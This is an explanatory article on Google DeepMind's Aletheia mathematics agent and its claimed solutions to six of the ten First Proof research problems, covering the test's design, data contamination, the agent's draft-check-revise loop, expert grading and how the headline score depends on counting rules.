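# Aletheia's solutions to six of the ten First Proof problems

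## The ten First Proof problems and how the test was set up

In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its mathematics agent, Aletheia, had solved six of the ten First Proof problems without human help. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) give this count in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. They gathered the expert verdicts themselves, partly from mathematicians with Google affiliations. Two of seven experts dissented on one problem, and the people who set the problems did not grade any of the solutions.

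First Proof is a project by research mathematicians that tests AI systems on problems from their own work whose solutions they have not yet published. Eleven mathematicians ("the organisers") released the first batch of problems on 5 February 2026. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) present this batch as a preliminary attempt to find out whether AI systems can solve research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". The name comes from baking, where the first proof is the stage at which the whole batch of dough ferments in one mass before the baker divides it into loaves. Aletheia is an agent, meaning software that calls a language model many times to draft, check and revise an answer. It uses Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

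The organisers set the test partly because they distrusted the existing evidence. One of them, Daniel Spielman of Yale, complained in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that almost all papers about people using language models for mathematics come from the companies that make the models. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said. The organisers took no funding for the project, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company while it ran. DeepMind's report on Aletheia is also such a company paper, but DeepMind did not choose the problems.

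### Proofs, lemmas and final answers

A proof is an argument that derives a conclusion from definitions and established results, in steps that a trained reader can check. In research-level work, the author has to find a method. The argument usually relies on theorems scattered through a specialised literature, and often only people in that field can tell whether a cited theorem applies.

Most of the First Proof problems are lemmas, the small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a bigger one and seldom publish alone. For example, Spielman contributed Problem 6, on graphs, which he proved while writing a paper on fast solvers for linear systems but left out because the main results did not need it. Problem 2, on representations of matrix groups, is a simplified form of a lemma from a forthcoming paper by Paul Nelson and Subhajit Jana. Problem 7, on lattices and manifolds, is more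 substantial. It appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book by the organiser Shmuel Weinberger, who later solved it with two co-authors. The authors had a proof of every problem before they released the set, so Scientific American was wrong to call it "unsolved".

Success in contest mathematics is weak evidence that a system can navigate a research literature and write an argument that specialists would accept. In 2025, a version of Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students that requires written proofs. But Olympiad problems are designed to have short solutions with school-level tools, and a gifted teenager can finish one in an hour or two.

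Benchmarks that check only final answers have a different weakness, which is that a system can get full marks for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems funded by OpenAI, requires an integer or a symbolic expression so that a computer can mark it without anyone reading the argument. RealMath, which collects questions automatically from newly posted papers, also relies on short answers. Eight of the ten First Proof problems are yes-or-no questions, and the answer to six of those is yes, so a program that always answered "yes" would get six right without proving anything.

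Problem 1 shows how different finding an answer can be from proving it. Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, set the problem, which concerns the $\Phi^4_3$ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Adding a fixed smooth function to every field gives a shifted distribution, and Hairer asks whether the original and shifted distributions assign probability zero to the same events. His solution first describes a tempting shortcut, which is to treat the measure as if it had an ordinary density. Dividing the shifted density by the original one then leaves a term that grows without limit, which suggests that the answer is no.

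The shortcut reaches the correct answer, which is no, but it relies on a quantity that does not exist as a random field. Hairer also gives a simple sequence of densities whose logarithms blow up even though the distributions converge, so the same reasoning gives false conclusions elsewhere. The shortcut would pass a test that checks only the final answer, but a journal referee should reject it.

### How the organisers built the batch

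The organisers met at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in early December 2025 to plan the test. Over the next few weeks they tried roughly 20 questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro to look for the limit of what the models could solve, and kept ten of them.

A question had to meet four conditions to stay in the set. The trials must not have turned up an earlier answer that the authors did not know about. The models had to be able to restate the question correctly in their own terms from a one-page statement. The question's author had to have a human proof of roughly five pages or less ready to release. No organiser could contribute more than one problem, and all of the eleven except Rachel Ward contributed one.

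Abouzaid and colleagues describe the ten problems as a sample from "the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are currently working on", which seems generous. They imposed the five-page cap because of the technical limits of public AI systems, and the cap and the one-page statement together pull the set towards small, self-contained questions. They acknowledge this when they write that many of the ten would not be publishable research on their own.

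The organisers posted the questions openly and the answers in encrypted form. They released the answers at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 13 February, which gave participants a little over a week to work on the problems. Participants could use any AI system in any way they liked. Internet search was allowed because working mathematicians can use it too. The organisers asked participants to share complete transcripts but could not enforce this.

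The organisers were stricter in their own trials, which were one-shot: they asked each system once, with no follow-up or second try. They expected that further prompting would have produced better answers. Public models got only Problems 9 and 10 right under these conditions, as Scientific American reported after the answers came out. An agent like Aletheia calls its model many times before it commits to an answer, so its score and a one-shot score measure different things.

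### Data contamination

Data contamination is the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data or in sources it can look up. It makes a score hard to interpret because, as an article from United Nations University explains, a tester cannot tell whether the system is solving the problem or recognising it. The difficulty is greater in research mathematics, where language models are very good at finding forgotten results in obscure papers. Scientific American reported that one recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math turned out to be a literature search result presented as new.

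The main defence was that the ten human proofs had never appeared online, in talks or in any other public forum. The organisers encrypted the proofs on 5 February, which kept them secret during the test and fixed their text. The solutions they released on 13 February are identical, so nobody could have quietly corrected a human proof after seeing what the machines produced.

Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician not involved in the project, told Scientific American that the problems "cannot be found in any LLM's training data". His claim is nearly right but has two gaps.

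The organisers admit in the paper that Google and OpenAI received some of the questions before the release, because the organisers tested them on the companies' products. They switched off the setting that shares chats for training, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. By the organisers' reading of the terms of service, Google may also keep a chat for up to three years if a human reviewer has looked at it, and OpenAI may keep one for longer than 30 days once it has removed the link to the user. Both companies therefore had some of the questions and their own models' attempts, but not the organisers' proofs. Anyone who read those logs would have had extra time to think, which matters in a test that lasts a week. The organisers do not suggest that anyone read the logs.

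The other gap is older work that comes close to the answer, and here encryption is no help. After the test the organisers listed what they had found:

- For Problem 1, a note with a very short sketch of the proof had been on Hairer's homepage for some time. One model simply cited it as if it were a full proof.
- Problem 9, on tensors, is a fourth-order version of a theorem about third-order tensors that its author, Joe Kileel, had published with two colleagues in 2024. Kileel says a model that found and understood that paper would have "a warm-start".
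- For Problem 10, on a numerical algorithm, the main idea of the best AI answer was already in an earlier paper that the problem's author, Tamara Kolda, did not know. The AI answer did not cite it. Kolda writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that what put her on the trail was the similarity of two AI-generated solutions.

Problem 5, on algebraic topology, is similar to this group because the human proof closely follows the outline of a published paper by Michael Hill and Carolyn Yarnall. Problems 2 and 7 are also related to published work. In his solution to Problem 2, Nelson cites a similar result from a 2020 paper by Andrew Booker, M. Krishnamurthy and Min Lee. Their result averages over many shifts of the chosen function, while his theorem needs only one. For Problem 7, a doctoral thesis by Fowler had already shown that the answer is no when the lattice contains an element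 of odd prime order. Weinberger's 2023 book includes a proof of that theorem but still presents the order-2 case as open, so the older argument did not directly extend to it.

For every problem credited to Aletheia except Problem 8, on smoothing surfaces, the organisers mention a close precursor in their notes and solutions. A correct proof of any of the other five may therefore draw on earlier work, and the only way to tell how much is to read the proof.

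### The ten problems

The wording below is a simplification. The original statements fill about three pages and are exact where these are loose.

| Problem | Field | The question in plain words | Answer wanted | Organisers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Does adding a fixed smooth function to the random fields of the $\Phi^4_3$ measure leave the same events with probability zero? | Yes or no, with proof | No |
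| 2 | Representation theory | Can one function, chosen in advance for a representation of a matrix group, make a certain integral finite and non-zero for every representation of the next smaller group, given a suitable partner function? | Yes or no, with proof | Yes |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Is there a random process that settles into a distribution given by certain polynomials, without using those polynomials in its rules? | Yes or no, with a construction and proof | Yes |
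| 4 | Polynomials with real roots | Under a special way of combining two polynomials, is the spread of the new roots at least the sum of the two old spreads? | Yes or no, with proof | Yes |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | For spaces-with-symmetry in a generalised sense, how can one read off a certain kind of connectivity from the parts that the symmetries leave fixed? | A definition and a characterisation, with proof | A criterion for each subgroup |
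| 6 | Spectral graph theory | Does every network contain a large set of points with only weak connections inside it? | Yes or no, with proof | Yes |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Can a certain type of symmetry group containing an element of order 2 be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover looks like a point to rational homology? | Yes or no, with proof | No |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Can one always smooth a polyhedral Lagrangian surface in four dimensions if exactly four faces meet at each corner? | Yes or no, with proof | Yes |
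| 9 | Tensor analysis | Do polynomial equations exist that detect exactly when the scaling factors on a family of tensors split into a simple product? | Yes or no, with a construction and proof | Yes |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | How can one quickly solve the large linear system that arises in fitting a tensor with missing entries? | An algorithm, with an analysis of its cost | An iterative method |

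Aletheia returned no solution to Problems 1, 3, 4 and 6. Problem 6 is the easiest of the ten to state exactly, and it gives a fair idea of what the others are like. A graph is a set $V$ of vertices with edges between some of them. If each vertex $v$ is given a number $x_v$, the graph's energy is the sum of $(x_s - x_t)^2$ over all edges $(s,t)$. Spielman calls a set $S$ of vertices "$\epsilon$-light" if the sum over only the edges with both ends in $S$ is at most $\epsilon$ times the full energy, whatever the numbers on the vertices. He asks whether there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every graph, for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, has an $\epsilon$-light set of at least $c\epsilon|V|$ vertices.

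In the complete graph, where every pair of vertices has an edge, a set of two or more vertices is $\epsilon$-light exactly when it contains at most $\epsilon|V|$ vertices. A fixed multiple of $\epsilon|V|$ is therefore the most that can be guaranteed in general. It is hard to find a set that large in every graph, including very irregular ones.

Spielman's proof gives $c = 1/42$. He builds $S$ one vertex at a time while controlling two quantities. One becomes infinite if $S$ stops being light, and the other measures how strongly $S$ connects to the rest of the graph. At each step, more than half of the remaining vertices are safe to add by the connection measure and at least half are safe by the lightness measure, so at least one vertex is safe by both. This overlap argument takes a line. Most of the work is in proving the "at least half" claim for the lightness measure, using eigenvalue inequalities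 that a checker has to follow one by one. A solution that asserted this claim without proving it would be incomplete, even if its answer and plan were right.

Some of the problems are also worded to rule out an easy solution. In Problem 3, Lauren Williams requires a "nontrivial" process because a standard method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, can produce a random process with any distribution from the formula for that distribution. Problem 2 is hard because the function must be chosen before the smaller group's representation. If the function may depend on that representation, the solution is well known. Language models gave the easy solutions to both problems in the organisers' trials, so a grader has to check that a proof answers the question as set before checking that it is valid.

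### What counted as a solution

The organisers define what counts as an answer in the FAQ on the project's website, and Feng and colleagues reproduce the definition. An AI system has answered a question if it can produce, "in an autonomous way", a proof that meets "the levels of rigor and scholarship prevailing in the mathematics literature". The system may not rely on a human for mathematical ideas or content, or for help isolating the core of the problem. Its citations should give precise statement numbers and point to peer-reviewed articles or arXiv preprints.

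This is a demanding standard. The citation rule requires precise statement numbers so that a reader can quickly catch invented sources. In the trials on Problem 5, some models cited lemmas that do not exist, and one invented a paper and credited the result to it.

The definition does not specify how many attempts a system may make, or whether a human may pick the best of them. The organisers also fixed no grading scheme. Correct proofs are not unique, so a marker cannot simply compare an entry with the human solution. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's own attempts, adds that correctness is hard to establish here without expert review. Abouzaid and colleagues say that the set "should not be considered a benchmark in its current form", because it has no grading scheme and ten questions are too few. They hoped the open trial would teach them how to prompt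 the systems, what format to ask for, how to grade, and whether they had missed any contamination.

In June, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) described the first batch as informal and said that the organisers enforced no rules and graded no solutions. The formal tests came later in the year. Any score on the first batch, including Aletheia's six, therefore depends on someone else's interpretation of the organisers' definition.

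### The parts of research outside the test

In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), Williams divides research mathematics into coming up with a good question, developing a framework for attacking it, and solving it. First Proof tests only the last phase. Abouzaid and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces. They call Grigori Perelman's proof a stunning achievement, but write that William Thurston first had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics for how such objects change. None of the ten problems requires work of that sort. Hairer said in an interview reprinted in The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that he had not seen "any plausible example" of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept, and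 a perfect score on the first batch would not have proved him wrong.

The participants also knew that each question had an answer and that the proof ran to about five pages. A researcher who meets the same statement as a hunch in the middle of a project cannot be sure that it is true or worth a month of work. Before any AI system saw the questions, the organisers had already found the lemmas inside larger projects and recognised them as crucial steps, which they say took significant effort.

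## How the Aletheia agent works

Aletheia drafts a proof, then checks and rewrites it until the check finds no fault or the agent runs out of attempts. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call its three parts the Generator, the Verifier and the Reviser. All three use a Gemini base model, the language model that does the reasoning, and read and write ordinary mathematical prose.

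The Generator drafts a full solution to the problem, and the Verifier reads it. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows the next steps in a flowchart. If the Verifier finds the draft correct, the agent returns it. If the draft needs minor fixes, the Reviser repairs it and the Verifier reads it again. If the draft has a critical flaw, the Generator starts over.

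The loop also stops when the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. On four of the First Proof problems, the agent either printed "No solution found" or returned nothing in the time allowed. DeepMind's team wanted the agent to abstain in such cases because few experts have time to check proofs. The team also suspects that many would accept fewer answers if those answers were more reliable.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had already built a similar pipeline in 2025 around models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the same models solved alone. Later agents use the same cycle, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares one of them to "one mathematician and a referee".

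### One problem in the loop

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom numbers and tracks on a website. Erdős-1051 is about increasing sequences of whole numbers $a_1 < a_2 < \dots$ that eventually grow at least as fast as $c^{2^n}$ for some $c > 1$. The question is whether the sum of all the terms $1/(a_n a_{n+1})$ must be irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Aletheia returned a proof that it must be. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) includes the full proof.

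The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the sum equals a fraction $p/q$. Let $P_n$ be the product of the first $n$ numbers in the sequence, and let $R_n$ be the part of the sum from the $n$th term onwards. Then $qP_nR_n$ is a whole number, because $P_n$ is a multiple of every earlier denominator. It is also positive, so it is at least 1. But if the sequence grows steadily, roughly like $L^{2^n}$, then $P_n$ grows like $L^{2\cdot 2^n}$ while $R_n$ shrinks like $L^{-3\cdot 2^n}$. So $qP_nR_n$ falls towards zero, which contradicts its being at least 1.

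The question sets only a minimum growth rate, so a sequence could grow at that rate for a long time and then jump. Most of the proof deals with this difficulty. It shows that if the sum were a fraction, $P_{n+1}$ could be at most a fixed multiple of $P_n^2$, and that this bound would force the growth to become steady.

A draft that assumed steady growth without proof would have a critical flaw, and the Generator should have to start again. Aletheia's actual output had a much smaller error. In one estimate it wrote "less than" where the two sides can be equal, which happens when neighbouring numbers in the sequence differ by 1. The argument needs only "at most", so the conclusion still holds. The Reviser is meant to fix such errors, but the Verifier let this one through and the human authors corrected it.

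### Why a separate check helps, and what it misses

A reasoning model writes out a long stretch of working before its final answer. Feng and colleagues noticed that when they separated the answer from this working and added suitable instructions, the model could find faults it had overlooked. They suggest two possible reasons, but tested neither. Training may have rewarded the model for guessing or bluffing, or pages of working in favour of a wrong claim may mislead the model into rating that claim as more probable. As evidence that the separation helps, they report that Aletheia outscores Deep Think, the system it uses, on the same base model.

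One example of such instructions is the prompt for an extra check that the team ran on Aletheia's First Proof answers. The prompt, which Feng and colleagues print in their First Proof report, requires the model to work out the right method for itself before judging a candidate answer, then check the answer line by line for fallacies, unstated assumptions and calculation errors. The check rejected a wrong answer to Problem 3, on random processes. It also marked one answer to Problem 7, on lattices and manifolds, as fixable and revised it, but experts found the revised proof critically flawed.

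That Problem 7 proof later became a test case for other AI checkers. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains that GPT-5.4 has trouble refuting it because counterexamples to the faulty step are hard to find on the web and are also missing from the model's own knowledge. The checker may also raise a false alarm by objecting to an assumption that specialists in the field leave unstated. A Verifier that runs on the same base model as the Generator faces a similar problem, since both have the same gaps in knowledge.

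The loop ends as soon as the Verifier approves a draft, so when the agent cannot solve a problem, each new attempt adds to the risk that the Verifier will approve a wrong proof. The wrong proofs it approves will tend to be the ones whose errors are hardest to see.

### Deep Think and the tools

Deep Think makes the base model explore several ideas in parallel before it answers. DeepMind can set how much computation this uses, called the inference cost. The paper does not explain how Deep Think combines the ideas.

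Aletheia adds Google Search and web browsing, mainly to stop the model from inventing sources. A model without search, when asked about a pretzel knot, cited a theorem from a nonexistent paper, with authors, journal and page numbers. Feng and colleagues found that internet access alone did not stop this, but that the model invented far fewer papers after extensive training in using the tools.

The errors that remained were harder to spot. In one answer, the model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain. Luong and Mirrokni overstate the benefit of search when they write that it prevents spurious citations, since the Aletheia paper still calls hallucination a common failure. Letting the model run Python code reduced its calculation errors only slightly, perhaps because it already made few.

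### Accuracy and inference cost

Before First Proof, DeepMind tested the agent on two sets of problems. IMO-ProofBench Advanced has 30 Olympiad-style problems, and human experts grade the proofs. FutureMath Basic is DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises. The team ran Deep Think without tools, and only once per problem at each level of computation so that nobody could pick the best of several answers.

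| System | IMO-ProofBench Advanced | FutureMath Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, July 2025 | 65.7% | not given |
| Deep Think, January 2026, best result | about 90% | about 38% |
| Aletheia on the January 2026 base model | 93% | about 46% |
| Aletheia, counting only problems it answered | 96% | over 82% |

Deep Think's accuracy on the Olympiad problems rose as the team increased the computation by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. The January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the July 2025 version's computation to reach the same score. More computation also helped on the PhD-level exercises, but accuracy rose unevenly and ended much lower. The team concluded that extra computation alone would not be enough for research problems.

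The last problem of the 2025 Olympiad shows why. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid under certain conditions. Using a very large amount of computation, Deep Think gave the right number, 2,112, and a plausible outline of a proof, but the outline relied on theorems that probably do not exist. DeepMind's experts thought the solution deserved between one and three points out of seven. When the team asked for a rewrite using only school-level methods, Deep Think produced a correct proof with a sixteenth of the computation.

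Aletheia's lead over Deep Think on IMO-ProofBench is small, since each of the 30 problems is worth more than three percentage points. In the first version of the paper, dated 11 February, Feng and colleagues reported a score of 95.1% for Aletheia. In the March version, they report 93% and attribute a score of 95% to a newer base model from February.

The gap is wider on FutureMath Basic, where Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the exercises. One exercise is to find the temperature at which a simple model of a magnet stops being evenly mixed. Deep Think made almost no progress on it, while Aletheia found the correct formula. Aletheia's write-up is incomplete, however, because it shows that one value satisfies the equations but only asserts that no other value does.

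### The Erdős study

Benchmark problems have already been solved, so the team tested the agent on unsolved ones by running it on all 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site. The test ran from 2 to 9 December 2025 and used a base model from November, which was substantially weaker than the January one.

Aletheia returned candidate solutions to 212 of the 700 problems. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, narrowed these down by 21 December, and domain experts then examined the remaining ones. They could not give a clear verdict on 12. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the correct ones solved a version of the problem that Erdős clearly did not intend, often a trivial one. That left 13 meaningful answers, or 6.5% of the 200.

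These figures are the best public measure of the agent's checking before First Proof. Leaving aside the 12 unclear cases, Aletheia did not produce a correct proof on 625 problems. It abstained on 488 of them, or nearly four in five, and returned a flawed proof on the other 137. Even so, two thirds of the answers that reached the experts were wrong, because the agent could solve so few of the problems.

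Only four of the 13 meaningful answers contained new results, and two of those settled just part of a longer question. In five other cases Aletheia had found a published solution, and in the remaining four it had worked out a proof that people later found in the literature. The study's 5 February revision had listed five new solutions, after the team learned that someone had already solved Erdős-935.

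"Open" on Bloom's site means only that nobody has reported a solution there. A few months earlier, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not list as solved (*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, 2025). Erdős-397 is nearly the same as a problem from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. The Aletheia study concludes that many of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and its experts thought that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper on its own.

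The new solutions also needed some repair. For Erdős-652, on distances between points in the plane, Aletheia cited a theorem that the authors could not find. Another paper has a similar theorem with different exponents, and the argument works once the exponents are corrected to match it.

The team later gave the 13 problems to Deep Think alone, on the same base model. It solved eight of them while using about twice as much computation per problem. This suggests that the loop helps, but the comparison favours Aletheia because the team chose problems that Aletheia had already solved. Deep Think may be able to solve others that Aletheia missed.

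### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Some AI systems, including DeepMind's AlphaProof, avoid the Verifier's weaknesses by writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean, in which every definition and step has an exact form. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules. A proof in prose has no such check. Aletheia's Verifier is a language model, and its approval is only a judgment of the text. Human experts have to read prose proofs, as Aarhus University explains in an article on a later DeepMind system.

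DeepMind chose to have Aletheia write proofs in prose because prose covers more mathematics than formal languages such as Lean. An article in Nature calls the limited range of mathematics that people can write in Lean "the big catch" of the formal approach. In early 2026 Feng and colleagues wrote that formal systems could not state the questions of interest in most research areas. That limit has been shifting. The Aarhus article reports that AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind presented in May 2026, resolved long-standing open problems, with a computer checking every proof.

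A proof can also be written in prose first and translated into Lean afterwards. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of the Erdős study, translated the proof of Erdős-1051 this way. The translation can be long. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), a Deep Think proof about a set of physical equations became about 10,000 lines of Lean.

A formal proof may also be hard for people to learn from. When an AI system solved Erdős-728 directly in Lean, a mathematician wrote *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) to explain the argument in prose. Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the statement it receives, so if someone had put the 50 misread Erdős problems into Lean with the same misreadings, the proofs would have passed.

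### Grading autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues worry that headlines about AI and mathematics make it unclear how much of a result came from the AI and how much the result matters, so they propose grading the two separately. The autonomy grade is H if humans did the core of the work, C if humans and AI both made essential contributions, and A if the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human help. Significance has five levels. They grade their own results as follows.

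| Level | Meaning | DeepMind's own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for a contest or a student exercise | A: Erdős-652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1 | New, but not enough for a research paper | A: Erdős-1051 |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable journal | A: one paper; C: two papers; H: two papers |
| 3 | Major advance, suitable for one of the five leading general journals | None |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | None |

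The A2 paper calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights. Aletheia supplied all the mathematics, and Tony Feng, who co-leads the project, wrote it up. Level 2 covers nearly everything that professional mathematicians publish, so the authors warn that an A2 grade does not mean AI now matches human mathematicians.

They also propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table listing, in order, what the humans asked or contributed and what the AI returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the follow-up paper to Erdős-1051 begins with a human posing the original problem and Aletheia solving it. The humans then proved a more general version and asked for a further "meaningful, interesting generalization". Deep Think proposed one, with a heuristic argument for it. The paper gets a C because the humans then extended that generalization and wrote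 the rigorous proof.

A card shows who did what in a successful project, but not how many other problems the team tried. The eigenweights paper, for example, came out of a wider trial on research-level problems, and the AI made no progress by itself on most of them.

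## The February 2026 run and its results

DeepMind's Aletheia team, which built the agent, ran it on the First Proof problems between 5 and 13 February 2026. The team also chose the settings, decided which answers to put forward and collected the verdicts. Abouzaid and Srivastava later noted that participants in the first batch ran the tests themselves. They listed the systems' autonomy as "Not verified". Almost everything known about the procedure therefore comes from Feng and colleagues, who published the raw prompts and outputs with their report.

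The Aletheia team calls the trial a limited study and says it does not represent Google's collective efforts on First Proof. Other people at Google were apparently trying the same problems, so the six-out-of-ten result covers only what the Aletheia team wrote up.

### From problem text to final answer

The team pasted the problems from the organisers' file into Aletheia unchanged. Agent A used the same base model as the February 2026 version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Agent B used the January 2026 base model, which DeepMind had already tested on Olympiad problems and PhD-level exercises. On each problem, an agent could return a candidate solution, meaning a proof it presented as finished, or abstain.

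The team then gave every candidate solution to Gemini 3 Deep Think for a further check, using a fixed prompt written in advance. The model had to act as a referee for a leading journal and choose one of three verdicts. CORRECT means the proof is flawless, and the model leaves it unchanged. FIXABLE means the approach is sound but the proof has minor errors, skips steps or lacks rigour, and the model must write out a complete corrected version. WRONG means the proof relies on invalid logic or would need a new approach, and it goes no further. The model also had to return its output in LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians use, so nobody had to reformat the answers by hand.

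Feng and colleagues report that no one intervened between the pasting of the problem and the final output. Experts then read the proofs, but the team did not go back to the model, even to ask what an unclear step meant.

Thirteen answers reached this filter, six from Agent A and seven from Agent B. The filter rejected Agent B's answer to Problem 3 (random processes). It marked Agent A's answers to Problem 5 (algebraic topology) and Problem 7 (lattices and manifolds) as FIXABLE and rewrote both. It passed the other ten as CORRECT.

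The filter was not very strict. Experts later rejected three of the twelve answers that passed it: Agent A's on Problem 7 and Problem 8 (smoothing surfaces), and Agent B's on Problem 5. If the verdict on Problem 3 was right, the filter caught one of four bad answers. It also marked Agent A's proof for Problem 2, on matrix groups, as CORRECT, although the proof cited two papers without the precise statement numbers the prompt requires. Feng and colleagues supplied the numbers in a remark.

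The filter ran on the same base model as Agent A, which may be a weakness. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that, in their own attempt at the ten problems, they often found it easy to lure a model into accepting its own proof. They considered strict audits by a different model crucial. DeepMind's filter rejected none of Agent A's answers, but there were so few that this could be chance.

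### The abandoned third variant

The team had also started a third agent, a variant of Agent A that overrode the usual control of the loop and forced it to use more computation for drafting. They stopped this agent to save computation, shortly after it had produced answers to Problem 2 and Problem 9, which is about tensors.

Agent B's answers would have brought those two problems to three attempts each. To keep to two attempts, the team did not start Agent B on Problems 2, 5 and 9 until the evening of 13 February, and did not read its answers until after the deadline. The late runs were only for later comparison. It is unclear why Problem 5 is in this group, since the third variant never answered it.

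"Best of two" therefore meant different things for different problems. On Problems 2 and 9 the team chose between Agent A and the abandoned variant, and on Problem 5 it had read only Agent A's answer. On the other problems it could choose between Agents A and B. The preferred answer to Problem 9 came from the abandoned variant, which is not one of the two agents in the published results. This does not change the score, because experts also accepted the answers from Agents A and B to that problem.

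### Results by agent

The verdicts below are the final ones, which the team settled on after the deadline. An answer counts as correct if the experts thought a journal could publish it after minor revisions.

| Problem | Agent A | Agent B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shifted random fields | No solution | No solution | None |
| 2, matrix groups | Correct | Correct | Agent A |
| 3, random processes | No solution | Removed by the filter | None |
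| 4, polynomials with real roots | No solution | No solution | None |
| 5, algebraic topology | Correct, after the filter's revision | Misread the question | Agent A |
| 6, graphs | No solution | No solution | None |
| 7, lattices and manifolds | Critically flawed, despite the filter's revision | Correct | Agent B |
| 8, smoothing surfaces | Inadequate | Correct according to five of seven experts | Agent B |
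| 9, tensors | Correct | Correct | Third variant |
| 10, numerical algorithm | Correct | Correct | Agent B |

Four of Agent A's six candidate solutions were correct. Agent B got five of six right if its solution to Problem 8 is counted as correct, and four otherwise. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* likewise treats A's proof for Problem 7 as invalid and B's as valid.

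The headline figure depends on how one combines the agents:

| Counting rule | Solved, with Problem 8 | Solved, without Problem 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred of two answers is correct (best of two) | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Agent B alone | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Agent A alone | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Both agents are correct | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

DeepMind openly states that it counts the better of the two agents' answers to each problem, and six is correct under that rule. Agent A alone would have solved four, failing on Problems 7 and 8, and Agent B alone would have solved five, failing on Problem 5. Taking the better answer helps most when the agents fail on different problems, as they did here.

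A best-of-two score also depends on someone choosing the better answer. On Problems 2, 9 and 10 either answer would have scored, and on Problem 5 the team had only one answer, so the choice mattered on Problems 7 and 8. If the team had chosen Agent A's answers to both, the score would have been four.

The team chose the right answers to Problems 7 and 8 without knowing that the score depended on either choice. Its notes from before the deadline suggest that expert judgment did not add these two problems to the total. The team labelled Agent B's answer to Problem 7 "Incorrect?" and preferred it to an answer that they were confident was wrong. On Problem 8, they thought both answers were correct.

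### What abstention is worth

Both agents ended up with no solution to Problems 1, 3, 4 and 6, so Aletheia offered proofs for only six of the ten problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* nevertheless reported that OpenAI and Google both posted responses to all of them.

Abstaining reduces the work of checking proofs. Suppose a mathematician gives all ten problems to both agents, reads Agent A's answers first, and turns to Agent B's only where A's answer is wrong or missing. She reads eight proofs, six from A and two from B, and finds solutions to six problems. If the agents had returned wrong proofs instead of abstaining, she would have read sixteen, ten from A and six from B, to find the same six solutions. Abstaining halves the number of proofs she reads, and it may save more than half of her time, since the error in a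 wrong proof can be hard to find.

The answers were also more reliable than in the Erdős study of December 2025, where about a third of the answers that experts could judge were technically correct. On First Proof, the figure was four in six for Agent A and five in six for Agent B. Feng and colleagues call this a promising increase in accuracy. The team had improved both the base models and the software around them since the earlier study, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The problems also differed, because every First Proof problem had a human proof of about five pages, while many of the Erdős problems had no known solution.

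Each agent also gave only six answers. Treating Agent A's six as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 96% for its rate of correct answers.

On Problem 3, Agent B returned a proof, which its own Verifier must have approved, but the separate filter removed it. The agent therefore did not really abstain. Feng and colleagues record this as "No output" and describe the agents' lack of output on all four problems as a self-filtering feature of Aletheia. The distinction makes no difference to someone who uses the whole pipeline. But as a measure of how well the agent recognises its own failures, Agent B's record is five correct answers out of seven, if Problem 8 counts.

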